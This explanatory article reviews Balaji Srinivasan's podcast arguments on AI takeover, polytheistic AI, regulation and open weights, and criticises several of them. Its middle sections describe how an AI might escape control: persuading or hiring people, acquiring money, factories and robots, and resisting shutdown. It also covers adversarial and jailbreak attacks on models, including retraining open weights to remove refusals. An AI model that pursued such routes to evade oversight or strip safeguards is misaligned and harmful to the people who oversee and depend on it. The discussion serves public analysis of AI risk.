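# Balaji Srinivasan's podcast and interview appearances on AI, 2022 to 2026

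## Who is Balaji Srinivasan, and where has he talked about AI?

Balaji Srinivasan is an investor and entrepreneur and a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He wrote *The Network State* (2022), a book about how to start a new country. He has given most of his views on AI in podcast conversations, which run from under an hour to nearly eight hours.

Srinivasan has a doctorate in electrical engineering and a master's in chemical engineering, both from Stanford, according to the biography printed above his July 2022 interview in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*. He has also taught statistics there. He co-founded Counsyl, which sold genetic tests to couples planning to have children, and he told Ferriss that he was working in genomics and machine learning long before people talked about either. By 2014, when he discussed inequality with Summers on the podcast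 episode *The Two Big Problems With Thomas Piketty's "Capital in the Twenty-First Century"*, he was a general partner at the podcast's publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Coinbase bought his startup Earn.com in 2018 and made him its chief technology officer, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Balaji Srinivasan on the Power and Promise of the Blockchain* (2018).

Srinivasan knows statistics as a practitioner, but he does not present himself as a frontier AI researcher. His fullest statement on AI is in a December 2023 interview on Cognitive Revolution, *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. He told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he was not on the cutting edge of research into inputs that fool neural networks, and asked whether he had the state of that research right.

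He also has a financial stake in some of his conclusions. Farnam Street's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2022) describes him as an early investor in many technology companies and crypto protocols, and he now proposes cryptography as a remedy for several problems that AI creates. His former firm, a16z, also invests in crypto and hosts many of the later conversations. Erik Torenberg, who interviewed him for a16z in April 2026, is a general partner there and co-hosted *The Cognitive Revolution* with Labenz in 2023. These interests and ties don't make his arguments wrong, but he often talks to friends and former colleagues, so an interviewer such as Labenz, who says openly where he and Srinivasan disagree, is more useful than the audience figures would suggest.

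### The appearances, and how far to trust the records

The records vary a lot in quality. Ferriss published a full transcript, which contains typos, as he warned it might. In it, Srinivasan defines a network state as requiring "an in-person level of stability". The show notes from The Tim Ferriss Show print that definition and a second version, which replaces "stability" with "civility" and adds a clause about consensual government that isn't in the spoken version. The transcript also has "have not priced the sin" where he almost certainly said "priced this in". Labenz's transcript misspells Counsyl as "Council".

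Srinivasan's own show, *The Network State Podcast*, uses automatic transcripts, which are worse on names. In the transcript of *Benedict Evans on decades of disruption* (2025), a16z, the venture capital firm where he and Evans worked together, appears as "a six and Z". That transcript is labelled "auto-generated", as is the one for *Vitalik on the return of Ethereum* (2025), a conversation with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Such transcripts are good enough for following an argument, but they are a poor basis for any claim that depends on a single word, name or figure.

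Show notes give even less detail. They show that a subject came up, but seldom what Srinivasan said about it. For some episodes they are the only evidence used here, including the outlines in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Network State Podcast* and the descriptions of two a16z episodes, *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026) and *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026). For his long 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, a computer scientist turned podcaster, the evidence is machine-written summaries and the official chapter list from the Lex Fridman Podcast.

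Some of the dates are also uncertain. My Podcast Data lists five episodes under 28 January 2024, which looks like the date of a bulk upload, and it dates the Buterin and Evans episodes nine days later than Srinivasan's own site does. The date of the Labenz interview is more reliable because Srinivasan gave it himself while answering a question, explaining that the field moves so fast.

The table lists Srinivasan's main appearances that are confirmed to cover AI. He hosts *The Network State Podcast*, so the people named in those rows are his guests.

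| Date | Show | With | Length | AI subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 (recorded) | The Tim Ferriss Show #606 | Tim Ferriss | Over 3 hours | Image generation, Chinese surveillance, Google's writing suggestions | Transcript from Ferriss |
| 2022 | Lex Fridman Podcast #331 | Lex Fridman | Nearly 8 hours | One chapter on AI and augmented and virtual reality | Chapter list from Lex Fridman Podcast |
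| 22 June 2023 | The Network State Podcast #4 | Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss | 50 min | A chapter on crypto and AI | Notes in My Podcast Data |
| 11 December 2023 (recorded) | The Cognitive Revolution | Nathan Labenz | Over 2 hours | Takeover, regulation, many AIs, work | Transcript from Cognitive Revolution |
| 28 January 2024 | The Network State Podcast #9 | Joe Lonsdale, investor | 1 hour | A chapter on which US and foreign states suit AI | Notes in My Podcast Data |
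| 7 July 2025 | The Network State Podcast #14 | Vitalik Buterin | 1 hr 15 min | AI as one topic among many | Automatic transcript from The Network State Podcast |
| July 2025 | The Network State Podcast #15 | Jeremy Howard, creator of fast.ai | 1 hr 13 min | AI research and education | Notes in My Podcast Data |
| 7 July 2025 | The Network State Podcast #16 | Benedict Evans, technology analyst | 2 hr 4 min | Amplified intelligence, user interfaces | Automatic transcript from The Network State Podcast |
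| 13 January 2026 | The Network State Podcast #25 | Stacy Herbert, El Salvador's National Bitcoin Office | 46 min | El Salvador's AI and robotics laws | Notes in My Podcast Data |
| 7 April 2026 | The a16z Show | Erik Torenberg | Not listed | The cost of checking what AI produces | Notes from a16z |
| 22 April 2026 | The a16z Show | Erik Torenberg and Theo Jaffee | Not listed | AI, media and cryptographic proof | Notes from a16z |

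These are not all of his appearances. a16z also lists a conversation with the journalist Taylor Lorenz about AI and media, and VoiceRank, a directory of podcast guests, lists more titles without dates, including one on the future of AI for *The a16z Show* and one on how AI will change politics, war and money. The same appearance can also be listed more than once. For example, a16z's *Balaji & Benedict Evans*, from February 2026, is a repost of the Network State Podcast episode.

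### The network state, and "God, State, or Network"

Two of his ideas from 2022 come back in nearly everything he later said about AI, although neither was originally about AI.

A network state, in short, is an online community that organises itself, acquires land and seeks diplomatic recognition. Srinivasan's full definition has about ten more conditions, and he told Ferriss that each guards against a way earlier attempts to found countries had failed. Would-be founders usually begin by looking for territory, which he thinks is the worst place to begin because people fight hardest over land. He would start with an online group that shares a single moral premise setting it apart from society at large. He calls this premise the "one commandment".

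His worked example is "sugar is bad". Members who believe this pool their money to buy gyms, a cul-de-sac and eventually perhaps a small town, and they stop sugar at the border. That changes what every shop and restaurant sells, but traffic rules and building codes stay the same. If the members lose weight, others apply to join. Later the community might give everyone a glucose monitor and then add other measures. It admits people as selectively as Harvard does, but anyone can leave, and he relies on that freedom to keep it from becoming a cult.

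Ferriss objected that leaving is not so easy, because some people lack the money to move, have ruined their relationships at home, or have children with someone who wants to stay. Srinivasan replied that a founder cannot be responsible for everyone who plans badly but can try to make leaving easier. He then turned to China, where he said the government was closing off ways to leave. He did not answer the point about children. That omission matters for his views on AI because he gives choice and exit the same weight when he argues about who should control it.

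"God, State, or Network" is Srinivasan's question about which force people treat as the most powerful in the world: an almighty God, the government and its army, or encryption and the networks that run on it. He asks what makes a person behave when nobody is watching. A believer fears hell, which Srinivasan described to Ferriss as a kind of decentralised law enforcement. A person without that belief relies on the police. Someone who trusts neither may put their faith in a network such as Bitcoin, whose code Srinivasan thinks a government cannot easily overrule.

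He then sorts political movements by the same test. Communists worshipped the state. Bitcoin maximalists, who regard every other digital asset as a sin, worship a network. Mid-century America was a mixture, fighting godless communists "for God and country". The scheme is good at explaining zeal and why some arguments about money sound like arguments about religion. But it can also be used to avoid answering people. Srinivasan told Ferriss that those who insist the dollar cannot lose its place as the world's reserve currency in a sense worship the US government. Some may, but others have economic reasons, and calling their belief a faith doesn't rebut those reasons. And because he allows hybrids, almost any movement seems to fit somewhere in the scheme.

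When Rudyard Lynch, who runs a YouTube channel on alternative history, recorded The Network State Podcast's *The Whatifalthist Crossover Episode* (2025) with Srinivasan, he named the question as the Srinivasan idea that had influenced him most, according to the episode's outline. By December 2023, Srinivasan had applied the same religious vocabulary to AI. He forecast "polytheistic" AI, meaning many powerful systems, each tied to a culture or group.

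### What he said about AI in 2022

Srinivasan said very little about AI in his long interview with Tim Ferriss on 1 July 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Ferriss asked which coming technologies he treated almost as assumptions, he left out AI and named human enhancement, which he prefers to call "optimalism", and augmented reality glasses that would look like ordinary spectacles.

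AI came up indirectly, while the two men were discussing how much the word "doping" prejudices people against drugs that improve the body. Srinivasan cited DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as proof that wording matters. He said three typed words produce a picture that might otherwise take tens or hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so a phrase works as "an extremely compact programming language", and changing the tone of a word changes the picture. He saw the same thing in crypto, where a dozen words can unlock a fortune, and in social media, where a hashtag can start a movement. He said academic word games had once bored him, but he now thought them "insanely important". The segment takes less than three minutes, according to the show notes.

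The other passages are shorter or more political:

- **China.** He thought it possible, though not certain, that somebody would attempt a coup against Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. He expected it to fail, and the state to answer with an "AI eye" that tore out any part of civil society that might have helped. Beijing would then sell the system to other governments as a guarantee of permanent rule.
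- **Google.** Its AI writing assistant had objected to the word "landlord" in a document. A company with billions of users, he argued, could steer language and thought through such suggestions without people noticing. His answer was to move to services built on blockchains.
- **India.** He mentioned AI audio generation in passing, as something that would soon hide an accent. The shock to labour markets that he had in mind was something else: roughly 800 million Indians getting fast, cheap mobile internet.

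In these passages, Srinivasan described AI as a tool for users, companies or governments. He didn't raise the possibility of an AI acting for itself, or of laws to restrain one, anywhere in the conversation. But he was already worried about concentrated control, and his later case against AI regulation is based on that worry.

AI is a similarly small part of the Fridman interview. The chapter on AI and augmented and virtual reality takes about 12 minutes of nearly eight hours, while the chapter on fixing the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, takes an hour and a half. Srinivasan and Smith (2022) discussed the book for a16z in November 2022, in *Balaji Srinivasan on The Network State*. The published description covers remote work and the future of the state but does not mention AI.

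Still, the Fridman conversation opens with a chapter on what Srinivasan calls the prime number maze, which bears on AI more than its title suggests. According to Video Highlight's *Balaji Srinivasan*, a machine-made summary, a rat can learn to turn at every second or third junction of a maze to reach some cheese. It cannot learn to turn at the prime-numbered junctions (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), because the rule is too abstract. A human would struggle too, unless they thought to count. Srinivasan suspects that much of life is like this, and that people keep failing because they aren't smart enough to see the underlying rule.

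He concluded that the limits of human thinking are mostly flaws that people should try to fix. According to Summify's *Balaji Srinivasan*, also written by a machine, he suggests better cognitive tools, including brain-machine interfaces. He admires Richard Feynman and Srinivasa Ramanujan for seeing what others could not, especially when others could check the result. He grants that some truths are provably out of reach but says an approximate answer is still worth having.

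This argument has a gap. A rat in the maze cannot distinguish a rule too hard for it to grasp from no rule at all, so its failure doesn't show how many of life's puzzles have a hidden pattern that a better mind could find. The argument also has an implication that neither summary shows him drawing. If minds well beyond the human level are possible and would see routes that people cannot, it matters a great deal whether those minds belong to enhanced humans or to machines.

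According to Summify, a discussion of how to define life led Srinivasan to imagine advanced chatbots demanding rights and dividing society over whether to grant them. He wondered what might then replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. His candidates were a "multiplayer" version of the test and agents that earn their own living. When he spoke to Labenz in December 2023, he was still working on the question, in an article called "Turing thresholds". By then the milestone that interested him was an AI that no longer needed people, which he thought would take breakthroughs nobody had yet made.

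## Why does he expect many AIs and no takeover by a single one?

Srinivasan made his case against an AI takeover in one long answer, nearly an hour into the December 2023 interview on Cognitive Revolution. Until then he had talked mostly about politics and which countries would let people build what. Labenz pointed out that all of this assumed AI would stay controllable. He said people who worry about AI safety see a world in which companies sue Indian AI firms in Indian courts as normal rather than frightening, and he asked how confident Srinivasan was that we would get such a world.

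Srinivasan was fairly confident that no single AI could get loose and run the world, for reasons he took from mathematics, robotics, company management and religion. He argued against fast takeoff, a scenario in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. But he said intelligence might well arise in silicon as well as in carbon, just as flight evolved separately in birds, bats and bees.

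### What an AI cannot work out

Srinivasan argues that thinking doesn't help with everything, in answer to a claim sometimes made by people who fear a superintelligence, that it could outwit everyone by thinking for a million years between moves. In a chaotic system, such as turbulent air, tiny initial differences grow into huge ones. He told Labenz he could put numbers on this but didn't. In the standard textbook version, if the first measurement is off by a small amount ε, the error after time t is roughly ε × e^(λt), where λ measures how chaotic the system is. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, at about t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε). Because of the logarithm, measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time, and measuring a thousand times more accurately extends it by only three times that amount. Srinivasan suggested that people could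 deliberately build systems this chaotic to make them "AI immune".

The other mathematical limit he cites is cryptography. A private key is a secret number, infeasible to guess, that lets its holder sign messages or control a device or account. However good an AI is at spotting patterns, it can't infer the key from the messages. He allowed that some of this would no longer hold if somebody proved that P equals NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Srinivasan restated the argument in 2025 in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, writing that AI "provably" cannot solve chaotic or cryptographic equations. The earlier wording was more accurate, because practical ciphers rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

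Neither limit does much to prevent a takeover, though. Both apply to people too, and an AI competing with people only has to forecast a little better or react faster. Thieves also tend to get around encryption by tricking whoever holds the key. Tomas Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, told a reader who raised Srinivasan's arguments that cryptography is no barrier if trickery still works when a very capable AI arrives.

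### "What is the actuator?"

An actuator is whatever turns a computer's output into physical action, such as a robot, a drone or a person following instructions. Srinivasan had built a genome-sequencing lab with industrial robots about ten years before the interview, and he remembered how hard it was. He thought writers on AI risk such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, skipped the step from output to physical action. So he kept asking Labenz what would kill him after he hit enter.

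He could think of only two answers. One is a person radicalised by typing into a chatbot, which he thought states already knew how to deal with because it looks like any other terrorist cell. The other is a machine, but to survive without people, an AI would have to command hundreds of millions of robots, enough to mine ore, build data centres and generators, and fight off human attack. He said this wasn't happening tomorrow, though he didn't call it impossible and at one point guessed that there might be enough connected drones in 5, 10 or 15 years.

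He quickly dismissed the more exotic routes. He considered self-copying nanomachines about as speculative as time travel, because the books proposing them are decades old and, as far as he knew, nobody had built one. He said an engineered virus would face the human immune system, which evolved to fight viruses. His answer about viruses is poor, and he undercut it later in the conversation when he blamed the US and Chinese governments for covid-19 and millions of deaths.

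His confidence depends on robots being far off, but by his own account they have come closer. He wrote in the 2025 essay that killer AI already exists in the form of drones and that every country is pursuing it. By April 2026, according to a16z's show notes, he was discussing why physical tasks are easier to automate than digital ones. If he is right about that, the shortage of actuators won't last.

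Labenz rejected the choice between a person and a drone. He said that humans hunted some large animals to extinction, but wiped out most of the recently lost species by taking land and resources for their own purposes until the animals ran out of room. He said AI could crowd people out in the same way.

Srinivasan replied that this was still the "normal world". Some people with AI would outcompete others, who would lose their jobs, but that was far from everyone being dead. Labenz agreed that job losses alone didn't scare him, and Srinivasan answered "Bingo". But Labenz also described an economy in which a language model directs smaller, specialised models. Researchers had already joined separately trained models with small connectors, and models linked this way exchange long lists of numbers that people cannot easily read. Over ten years, or a century, people might first lose track of what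 such systems were doing and then lose control of them, even without a fast takeoff.

Srinivasan said he expected something like that, at least the economic disruption, and compared it with the collapse of farm work in America since 1900. He doesn't seem to notice that this weakens his main reason for thinking AI can't take over, which is that it needs people to power it, maintain it and tell it what to do. If AI makes most people unnecessary, that protection disappears. Farm workers could move to jobs that tractors couldn't do, but in Labenz's examples humans no longer helped at all. Computers now play better chess alone than with a human partner, and in a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases, the AI alone did better than doctors working with it.

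Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, made a fuller case for the "normal world" on the podcast Bankless. He argued that new AI capabilities reach society slowly because companies have to turn them into products, users have to learn to work with them, and then business models and much else have to change, which is the slowest step. This gives people time to notice trouble and respond. But Labenz was worried about a slow process to begin with, so the extra time helps only if people use it to respond.

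### Can people switch it off?

Srinivasan thinks AI safety people have talked themselves into forgetting that AI can be switched off. A rogue program would have to run on devices that use one of a few operating systems, and Apple or Google can push an update to a billion of them. He also liked the idea that anyone with a copy of a model could search it for inputs that break it, much as researchers had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that a good human player would easily have stopped. He said the closest thing to software that nobody can switch off is Bitcoin, and even Bitcoin survives only because millions of people keep it running.

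Bitcoin is an odd example to support his argument. People choose to run it, some because the network pays them and others because they hope to profit, and this has kept it running through years of hostility from governments. An AI that made money for whoever hosted it might attract similar support. An AI's dependence on people is good protection if everyone wants to shut it down, but much weaker if a few million people find it useful.

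He also assumed that a person always directs the AI. In his view AI is amplified intelligence, which multiplies that person's ability, so an AI as capable as Elon Musk just means another 20 or 30 people like Musk. Labenz replied that this was only partly true even then. A programmer could give a language model a goal and run it in a loop, where it plans, acts, looks at the result and plans again. In 2023 such agents usually got stuck, but Labenz attributed this to weak models and saw no obstacle in the design.

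In the 2025 essay, Srinivasan still held that agents weren't truly independent of their users, because they couldn't set complex goals or properly check their own output. The claim about goals now looks weak. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours on the evaluation group METR's graph, according to *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, an early 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. This means the model finishes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person that long. An agent doing tasks of that size makes many decisions that nobody specified.

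In 2023 Srinivasan also told Labenz that it was a mistake to talk about an AI's agency, because the one acting was a human. That is hard to reconcile with a program that can do nearly two days' worth of skilled work from one instruction. He could still fairly say that people can turn the program off.

### Persuading people and commanding robots

Srinivasan says that an AI that makes up for its lack of robots by persuading people to act for it runs into the principal-agent problem, in which the person giving the orders (the principal) and the person carrying them out (the agent) want different things. He counts the possible outcomes, starting with a chief executive and one employee. Each can win or lose, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes. A second employee makes it 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and n people make it 2^n, which for a boss and a thousand employees is a number with 302 digits. With two employees,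 everybody wins in only one of the eight outcomes, and in the other seven somebody loses and may have a reason to defect.

Startups align employees' interests with the company's by giving them shares, so that everyone gets richer if the company does well. An AI would need some equivalent for each of its followers. Drones wouldn't need one, because they have no interests of their own. He compared them to his hand, which goes up when he tells it to.

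But the number of combinations doesn't show that coordination is hard. A thousand light switches have 2^1000 possible settings, yet turning them all on takes at most a thousand flicks. Similarly, an employer can offer each worker a wage, which the worker compares with their next best offer. Nobody has to search through every combination of winners and losers, so the work grows roughly with n, not with 2^n. Coordination is harder when one person's choice depends on what everyone else does, as in a mutiny, and Srinivasan does mention coalitions in which some employees gain at the others' expense. But armies face the worst form of this problem, because they ask people to risk their lives, and most of them hold together most of the time.

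His stronger argument is that people refuse to do things that are plainly against their interests. But hired workers seldom know what the whole project is for. In his reply on Uncharted Territories, Pueyo argued that an AI, needing only money, could open companies and bank accounts online, hire remote workers, and send blueprints to Chinese factories that would make and ship the parts. Ordinary businesses do each of these things every day, though Pueyo's suggestion that the AI might have its own factories within months is a guess.

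An AI with enough robots wouldn't need to persuade anyone. But by the time there are that many robots, Srinivasan expects each to obey only the holder of its private key, so no AI could seize them all at once. He thinks cryptocurrency made this practical by giving people a financial reason to look after their keys. Cryptographers had spent years urging people to keep them secret and always to hand, but people kept losing or exposing them. People who make either mistake with a crypto wallet lose real money, and he said hundreds of millions of people now have such keys.

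This fits badly with his argument about the off switch. If Apple can update a billion devices at once, then whoever controls Apple's signing keys has a great deal of power over them. A robot maker would probably want the same arrangement, for the same good reasons. Keys divide control of the robots only if many people hold them. And an owner who lets an AI agent use the key gives it control of the robot, so the agent doesn't have to break the cryptography.

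### One god or many

Srinivasan also offers a cultural explanation for the fear of a single all-powerful AI. He calls the fear "Abrahamic", after the religions that trace themselves to Abraham and worship one God. In one thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Srinivasan sees this as a retelling of the story of a vengeful God turning people into pillars of salt.

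His alternative to a single dominant AI is polytheistic AI, in which many AIs fight a "war of the gods" like the quarrels of Zeus and Hera. China has spent decades building its own, completely government-controlled versions of American products such as social media, so he expects at least an American AI and a Chinese one. India, which he considers more at ease with many gods and many centres of power, would add more. He suggests that an AI might appear to its followers as Jesus or Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, while engineers maintained it behind the scenes as priests tend a temple.

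Srinivasan's forecast is better than his explanation, because a fear can have religious roots and still be justified, and the optimists have a religion of their own. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes the dream of futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, in which technology mends the world, extends life and frees the mind from the body. Srinivasan's enthusiasm for human enhancement has much in common with this dream.

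Many AIs are also not obviously safer than one. In September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, discussed with Luisa Rodriguez a future run by a few superintelligent AIs. According to the episode's description, they would in effect control everything, including robot armies and the information people see. A balance of power stops any one AI from winning, but people stay in charge only if the competing AIs still answer to people. Srinivasan told Labenz that "maybe" civilisation would eventually have an AI brain at its centre, coordinating everyone, but he thought this was a long way off.

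### Has anyone pulled ahead?

In the 2023 interview, Srinivasan said he was writing a longer piece on the limits of AI with Martin Casado, an a16z partner. They discussed the subject with Torenberg on *The a16z Show* on 28 July 2025. This account of the episode relies on a16z's show notes and a machine-written summary. The notes list a chapter called "Decentralized AI and the End of Fast Takeoff". According to the summary, the discussion included the argument from chaos again and a forecast of American, Chinese and open-source AIs.

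The essay that accompanies the episode relies more on observation than the 2023 argument did. Srinivasan wrote that many models from many factions had converged on similar abilities, and that none had a huge lead. He called the result "constrained AI", which costs money to run, cannot solve certain equations, and needs people to prompt it, check its work and tell it what is happening in the physical world. He added that these limits might be overcome.

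According to third-party notes on *Moonshots EP 191*, he made the same case on the podcast in August 2025, arguing that no fast takeoff had happened and that models kept overtaking one another by narrow margins. Dave Blundin, also on the show, was less sure that this would last. He said AI companies were diverting computing power from consumer products to improving their own models, and he estimated that within five or six months it would be clear whether self-improvement would produce a single winner.

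In 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, Casado had given Labenz his own reasons for expecting no takeoff. AI has made steady progress for 80 years, he said, and each breakthrough that looked like the last step turned out to handle only one more kind of problem. He attributes this to a "heavy-tailed" universe, in which rare cases together outnumber common ones. Most Google searches repeat earlier ones, for example, but most distinct searches are unusual. A system that does well on familiar work therefore keeps running into exceptions on new work. He cited self-driving cars, which by his figures still had unit economics three times worse than Uber's after 20 years and nearly $100 billion.

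In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Shapira replied that ten years earlier he could easily have listed things AI couldn't do, such as chatting in English or drawing a picture to order, but that such a list had become hard to write. Casado's argument explains delays well, but humans face the same exceptions and manage. The summary of the 2025 episode includes an unattributed counterargument, probably Casado's, that humans can't handle all that complexity either, which is why they build software. That counterargument is weaker now that AI also writes software.

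The forecast of many AIs has held up so far. Blundin's window closed in early 2026 without a single winner. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also thinks many AIs are more likely than one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale up, and the gaps between competitors are small.

The leading group is small, though. In March 2026 Mowshowitz counted only three "live players", Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to a machine summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!* (2026). Three American companies fall short of the AI god for every culture that Srinivasan expects. As Blundin pointed out, public rankings also miss anything the companies haven't released.

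The gaps stay narrow only while everyone improves at about the same pace. Mowshowitz thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, was already beginning. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* in May that people might soon build an AI that could develop its own successor. If they are right, a small lead could grow, because the developer with the best model would also have the best help in building the next one.

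## Who does he think should control AI?

Srinivasan expects there to be many AIs, and he thinks neither the US nor the Chinese government should control them. In December 2023 he told Labenz it would be good if everybody had a model, and by June 2026 he was urging software developers to run one on their own laptops.

### "AI control" and the "software FDA"

On Cognitive Revolution in 2023, Srinivasan said the US government doesn't care about AI safety and really wants "AI control". He thought Washington was starting to build a "software FDA", which would slow computing with red tape, as he believes the FDA has slowed medicine. He expected "Blue America", his label for Democratic-leaning professionals and institutions, to support this because AI threatens their jobs. He said people who worry about AI safety were also helping, by handing power to a government that would use it for something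 else.

As evidence that this had begun, he cited an executive order that President Biden had signed six weeks earlier. The order required developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, but it banned nothing. Srinivasan joked that it amounted to saying 640K of compute should be enough for everyone, a play on a remark about computer memory wrongly attributed to Bill Gates, and he later called it a compute ban. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

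Srinivasan knew the threshold was high, but he objected to the precedent. "Slippery slope isn't a fallacy," he told Labenz. "It's literally how things work." He said that the first US income tax form was simple and only the very rich had to worry about it, and that AI rules would spread downwards in the same way.

He has been partly right. The federal rule disappeared before anyone could tighten it, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 to define the models it covers. That law has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) counts three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None is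 law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is close to what the FDA does with drugs, so "software FDA" is a fair description of the bill, though it was a poor one of Biden's order.

That still doesn't prove there was a slippery slope. Rules can also tighten because what they cover has become more dangerous, and AI models can do far more now than they could in 2023.

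Srinivasan distrusts the federal government because of its record, and his main example is nuclear power. He said America got nuclear bombs but not cheap electricity, because fear-driven rules in the early 1970s stopped progress. He blamed the principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Under that principle, if a plant becomes cheaper to run, its owner can afford more protection, so regulators can keep adding requirements until nuclear power costs as much as other sources of power.

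This explanation is plausible but incomplete. American utilities also cancelled reactors in the 1970s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. France built most of its reactors in about 15 years through a state-owned utility, so government control doesn't necessarily lead to stagnation.

His other main example is covid-19. In a prepared question about what would justify a limit on compute, Labenz noted that the most common near-term answer was the risk of someone engineering a new pathogen. Srinivasan replied that the US and Chinese governments were the pathogen engineers, so putting them in charge of prevention was "the ultimate fox guarding the henhouse". He said it was "credibly alleged" that the US had funded the virus in Wuhan.

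That claim is disputed. The US funded some research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but nobody has shown that this work produced the pandemic virus, and US intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or an infected animal. Even if Srinivasan is right, a laboratory accident would be a case of dangerous research with too little outside supervision. That would be a better argument for inspectors who are independent of governments than for having no inspectors.

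He also thinks the American state is becoming too weak to regulate anything. He said people who expect it to make AI safe have put the government in God's place and are "praying to a dead god". He showed Labenz a graph of interest payments overtaking defence spending, and compared AI regulation by Washington to asking the Soviet Union to regulate the internet in 1989. Some of his examples are wrong. He claimed California had spent $100 billion on its high-speed railway, but that was roughly the projected cost, and the state had spent closer to a tenth of it.

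Srinivasan fears that the government will strangle AI, but he also calls it too weak to regulate the technology. These views are consistent because he expects Blue America to have "more power over fewer people", enforcing strict rules at home while China, India and even Texas go their own way. His prediction can be tested. If he is right, AI companies should either leave the places that regulate them or fall behind rivals elsewhere.

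He also separates safety from control more sharply than his own definition of safety allows. Later in the interview, he said AI safety means being able to turn an AI off and stop it from controlling drones, which requires someone to have a lot of control over AI.

### Do open weights mean safety?

Srinivasan would give everyone control of AI by publishing the weights. "Open weights means safety," he told Labenz, though he called this a conjecture. His reasoning was that anyone with the weights can search for inputs that break a model, and he thought this search would always turn up some "power words" to shut it down. He said nobody can copy a human brain and search it this way, although people have still found optical illusions that fool most of us.

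The idea came up while they discussed the attack on a superhuman Go program. Labenz said the target was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, but it was KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to play against it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). The correction supports Srinivasan's argument, because anyone can download KataGo and practise against it, whereas DeepMind never released AlphaGo's weights.

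He thought developers could probably fix such weaknesses, and asked Labenz whether anybody had. Labenz knew of no design that had been shown to be robust. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

Language models have done somewhat better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a model against another model that keeps attacking it. This training cut the success rate of attacks written in readable language from nearly half to a tenth or less, but an attack calculated from the model's weights still worked about a quarter of the time. So having the weights helps an attacker, as Srinivasan supposed.

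These attacks are jailbreaks, which get a language model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. They don't switch the model off, and the weakness Srinivasan wants to use as an off switch is just as useful to a criminal who wants the model's help. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

The power words also have to reach the AI. The attack on the Go program worked because the program must respond to every move its opponent makes. A rogue AI running on somebody else's computers would not have to respond to what its opponents send it. Its operator could also alter the weights, so a phrase that stopped the public version might not stop the altered one.

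### A pathogen laboratory in every home

Srinivasan also argued that spreading AI widely is good in itself, because nobody has an advantage if everybody has a model. Labenz said proliferation would be hard to contain because joining existing models took only a couple of days of computing. Srinivasan called this "really good".

Labenz agreed up to a point. He thought that Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had helped safety researchers by letting them study its inner workings. Srinivasan replied that AI safety people had opposed its release, and Labenz said that some had and some hadn't. He said they worried mainly about models that might come soon, whose effects would be very hard to predict once everybody had them.

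Labenz ended with his best objection, an analogy to virus research. Like Srinivasan, he thought there was a significant chance that covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. But he said it would be a mistake to conclude that every home in the world, rather than a few government laboratories, should have a kit for making viruses more dangerous. Some of the world's 8 billion people might find life-saving drugs, and others might find new pathogens. Labenz thought the push to make powerful AI small enough to run in every home was a similar mistake, and he blamed tribal thinking for it.

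Srinivasan conceded that one option being bad doesn't make its opposite good, and that people might have to get to "option G" to find a good one. But he called asking the US or Chinese government to act an "extremely bad option". He compared the promise "We will protect you from AI" to a startup pitch. As an investor, he said, he might hear ten founders pitch a social network in the same words, but only one would be building Facebook. He could imagine a government competent enough to keep that promise, but not this one.

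This doesn't answer the objection. Labenz had asked whether it was safe to give everybody a laboratory, and Srinivasan explained why he didn't trust the inspector. He never said what option G was. His argument that nobody would have an advantage doesn't answer the objection either, because a leaked virus spreads however many people own laboratories. Anyone who believes that one laboratory killed millions of people should be terrified of giving one to each of 8 billion people.

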